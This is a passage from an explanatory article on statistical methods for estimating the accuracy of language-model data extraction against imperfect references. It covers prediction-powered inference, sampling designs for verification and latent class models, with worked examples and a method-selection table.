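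A 9% reduction has about the same effect as verifying 10% more items, so the simpler version is a modest improvement. The constraints also introduce a small bias. In a simplified analysis with fixed error rates, the researchers show that this bias remains however many items the evaluator adds, so the unconstrained methods eventually perform better. The gains were largest with few verified items, when an evaluator would most want them.

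### Choosing the items to verify

All these methods need a verified sample that represents the whole set, so reviewers can't pick the documents that are easiest to check or reuse the ones developers used to tune the prompt. At an accuracy of about 95%, a standard error of one percentage point requires roughly 475 verified items drawn at random.

Items can have different chances of selection. Egami and Shin (2026) explain in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* that an item's chance may depend on anything the evaluator has already observed, as long as that chance is known and never zero.

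This lets a team concentrate on mismatches without the bias that comes from checking only mismatches. In the example, the large set has 1,000 mismatches and 9,000 matches. If reviewers verify 150 of the mismatches and 250 of the matches, each verified mismatch represents 6.7 items and each verified match represents 36. With the error rates assumed above, the standard error falls from 0.9 to 0.7 points for the same 400 checks. But each hidden error among the verified matches adds 36 errors to the estimate, so the exact figure isn't very reliable if reviewers find only two or three.

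Rare fields need more careful sampling. If 5% of contracts have an exclusivity clause, a random sample of 400 would include about 20 of them. Even if the model found all 20, its true sensitivity could be as low as 86%. A better plan is to verify every contract that the model or the reference marked as having the clause (about 69 of the law firm's 1,000) and a random sample of the rest.

Errors cluster within documents, so 400 fields from 20 invoices contain less information than 400 fields from 400 invoices. A formula that treats the fields as independent observations will give a confidence interval that is too narrow. Fiedler recommends the bootstrap, which repeats the calculation on many random resamples of the data, drawn in a way that matches the evaluation's design. For extraction, this usually means resampling whole documents and, when comparing two models, keeping both models' outputs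 on each document together.

The verified answers have to be right, because PPI cannot detect mistakes in them. If reviewers accept the model's wrong answer on 1% of items, the estimate will be one percentage point too high, no matter how many items they verify. Reviewers should therefore work blind, and a second reviewer should check at least some of their work.

### Several references and no verified answers

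Sometimes an evaluator has several imperfect sets of answers, from annotators or models, and no practical way to establish the true answers. Latent class models estimate the unknown true answers together with each source's error rates. The best-known version, which Dawid and Skene published in 1979, gives each source its own error rates but assumes that the sources' errors are independent given the true answer.

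A simple case shows how agreement alone can reveal accuracy. Suppose systems X, Y and Z answer the same yes/no questions, and each is equally accurate on documents where the answer is yes and where it is no. For X and Y, with accuracies x and y,

2 × (share on which they agree) − 1 = (2x − 1)(2y − 1)

X and Y agree on 86% of items, X and Z on 81.5%, and Y and Z on 78%. Doubling each rate and subtracting 1 gives 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56. Multiplying the two values that involve X and dividing by the third gives (2x − 1)² = 0.72 × 0.63 / 0.56 = 0.81, where x is X's accuracy, so x is 95%. The same calculation gives 90% for Y and 85% for Z.

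Now suppose the accuracies stay the same but X and Y share some errors, so both fail on 2.5% of items instead of 0.5%. They then agree on 90% of items instead of 86%, and neither one's agreement with Z changes.

| System | True accuracy | Estimate with independent errors | Estimate when X and Y share errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 95% | 95.0% | 97.4% |
| Y | 90% | 90.0% | 92.2% |
| Z | 85% | 85.0% | 83.2% |

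The method overestimates the accuracy of two systems that make the same mistakes and underestimates the accuracy of the one that works differently. If X and Y are language models with similar training and Z is a person, the estimates will tend to favour the models.

The general model assumes that, given the true answer, the sources err independently. Each source has its own sensitivity and specificity, so three sources and the prevalence make seven unknowns. Three yes/no answers can form eight patterns, whose shares add up to one, so the data provide seven independent values. The model can usually fit these exactly even if its assumption is false, so the data may not reveal the problem. Two sources give five unknowns but only three independent values, so there is no unique solution. Four sources give nine unknowns and fifteen independent values, which leaves six to check the fit. The evaluator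 must also assume that at least one source is better than chance, since otherwise reversing every answer would fit equally well.

Egami and Shin relax the independence assumption, requiring only that errors be independent given the true answer and the observed features of the item, such as its length, language or difficulty. Suppose a fifth of the pages are poor scans, and two models each misread 30% of those but only 2% of the others. Each model is wrong on 7.6% of all pages. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 0.6% of pages, but both are wrong on 1.8%. An evaluator who records scan quality can account for this extra overlap, because the errors are independent within each group of pages. The method doesn't help if both models report the pre-tax sum as the total because they interpret the field the same way, unless some recorded feature explains when they do it.

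They also recommend sources likely to fail in different ways. An evaluator can put all the GPT models in one group, all the Claude models in another and an open model in a third. Models within a group may share errors, as long as the groups are independent of one another. Human annotators who haven't seen the other answers can form a group too, even if they are less accurate than the models. With four or more sources, the evaluator can also repeat the estimate with different sets of three and check whether the results agree. Agreement doesn't prove independence, since an error that all the sources share would affect every set.

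Egami and Shin tested the method in a simulation with 12,973 political advertisements, where they made the errors independent by design. The method estimated how much the tone of advertisements differed between Facebook and television, and about 95% of its 95% intervals contained the true difference. When the majority vote of the same three sources was treated as the truth, only 2% of the intervals contained the true difference.

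Their test on real data is more informative because the errors were not independent by design. They used 1,412 online complaints in China to estimate how accusing local officials of wrongdoing affected whether a complaint reached higher authorities. Experts had labelled every complaint, so the researchers could check how often each method's 95% intervals contained the result from the expert labels.

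| Labels used | Share of intervals that contained the expert result |
|---|---|
| One language model, treated as the truth | 15% to 57% |
| Three language models, no verified labels | 86% |
| Verified labels for 500 complaints, plus the models | 98% |

The combined models did much better than any single one, but their intervals missed the true value almost three times as often as the intended 5%. Two of the three were GPT models, which goes against the researchers' advice and may explain some of the extra misses. The target was also a relationship between two variables rather than a model's accuracy, so the figures are only a rough guide for extraction. Egami and Shin recommend collecting at least a few verified labels when independence is in serious doubt, as it usually will be for language models reading the same documents.

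### Matching the method to the data

The choice of method depends mostly on whether anyone can verify a random sample. If nobody can, and the model and reference are likely to share errors, an evaluator who knows only the reference's error rate e should report the model's error rate as a range from |d − e| to d + e, where d is the rate at which the model and reference disagree.

| Available data | Method | Main assumption | Main weakness |
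|---|---|---|---|
| One reference with error rates known from an audit | Correction formula, over a range of rates | Independent errors | Unstable for rare fields |
| One reference with a known error rate, shared errors likely | Range from d and e | The error rate is right | Often too wide to rank models |
| A random verified sample and a large cheap reference | Weighted PPI | Verified answers are right | Little gain from a weak reference |
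| The same, with only a few dozen verified items | Constrained estimate of the error rates | The true rates lie within the ranges | Small bias that more data doesn't remove |
| A verified sample and a cheap reference that is wrong more often than the model | Verified sample, with or without weighted PPI | Verified answers are right | Precision depends on the verified sample |
| Three or more imperfect references, nothing verified | Latent class model | Independent errors given the truth and recorded features | Favours sources that share errors |
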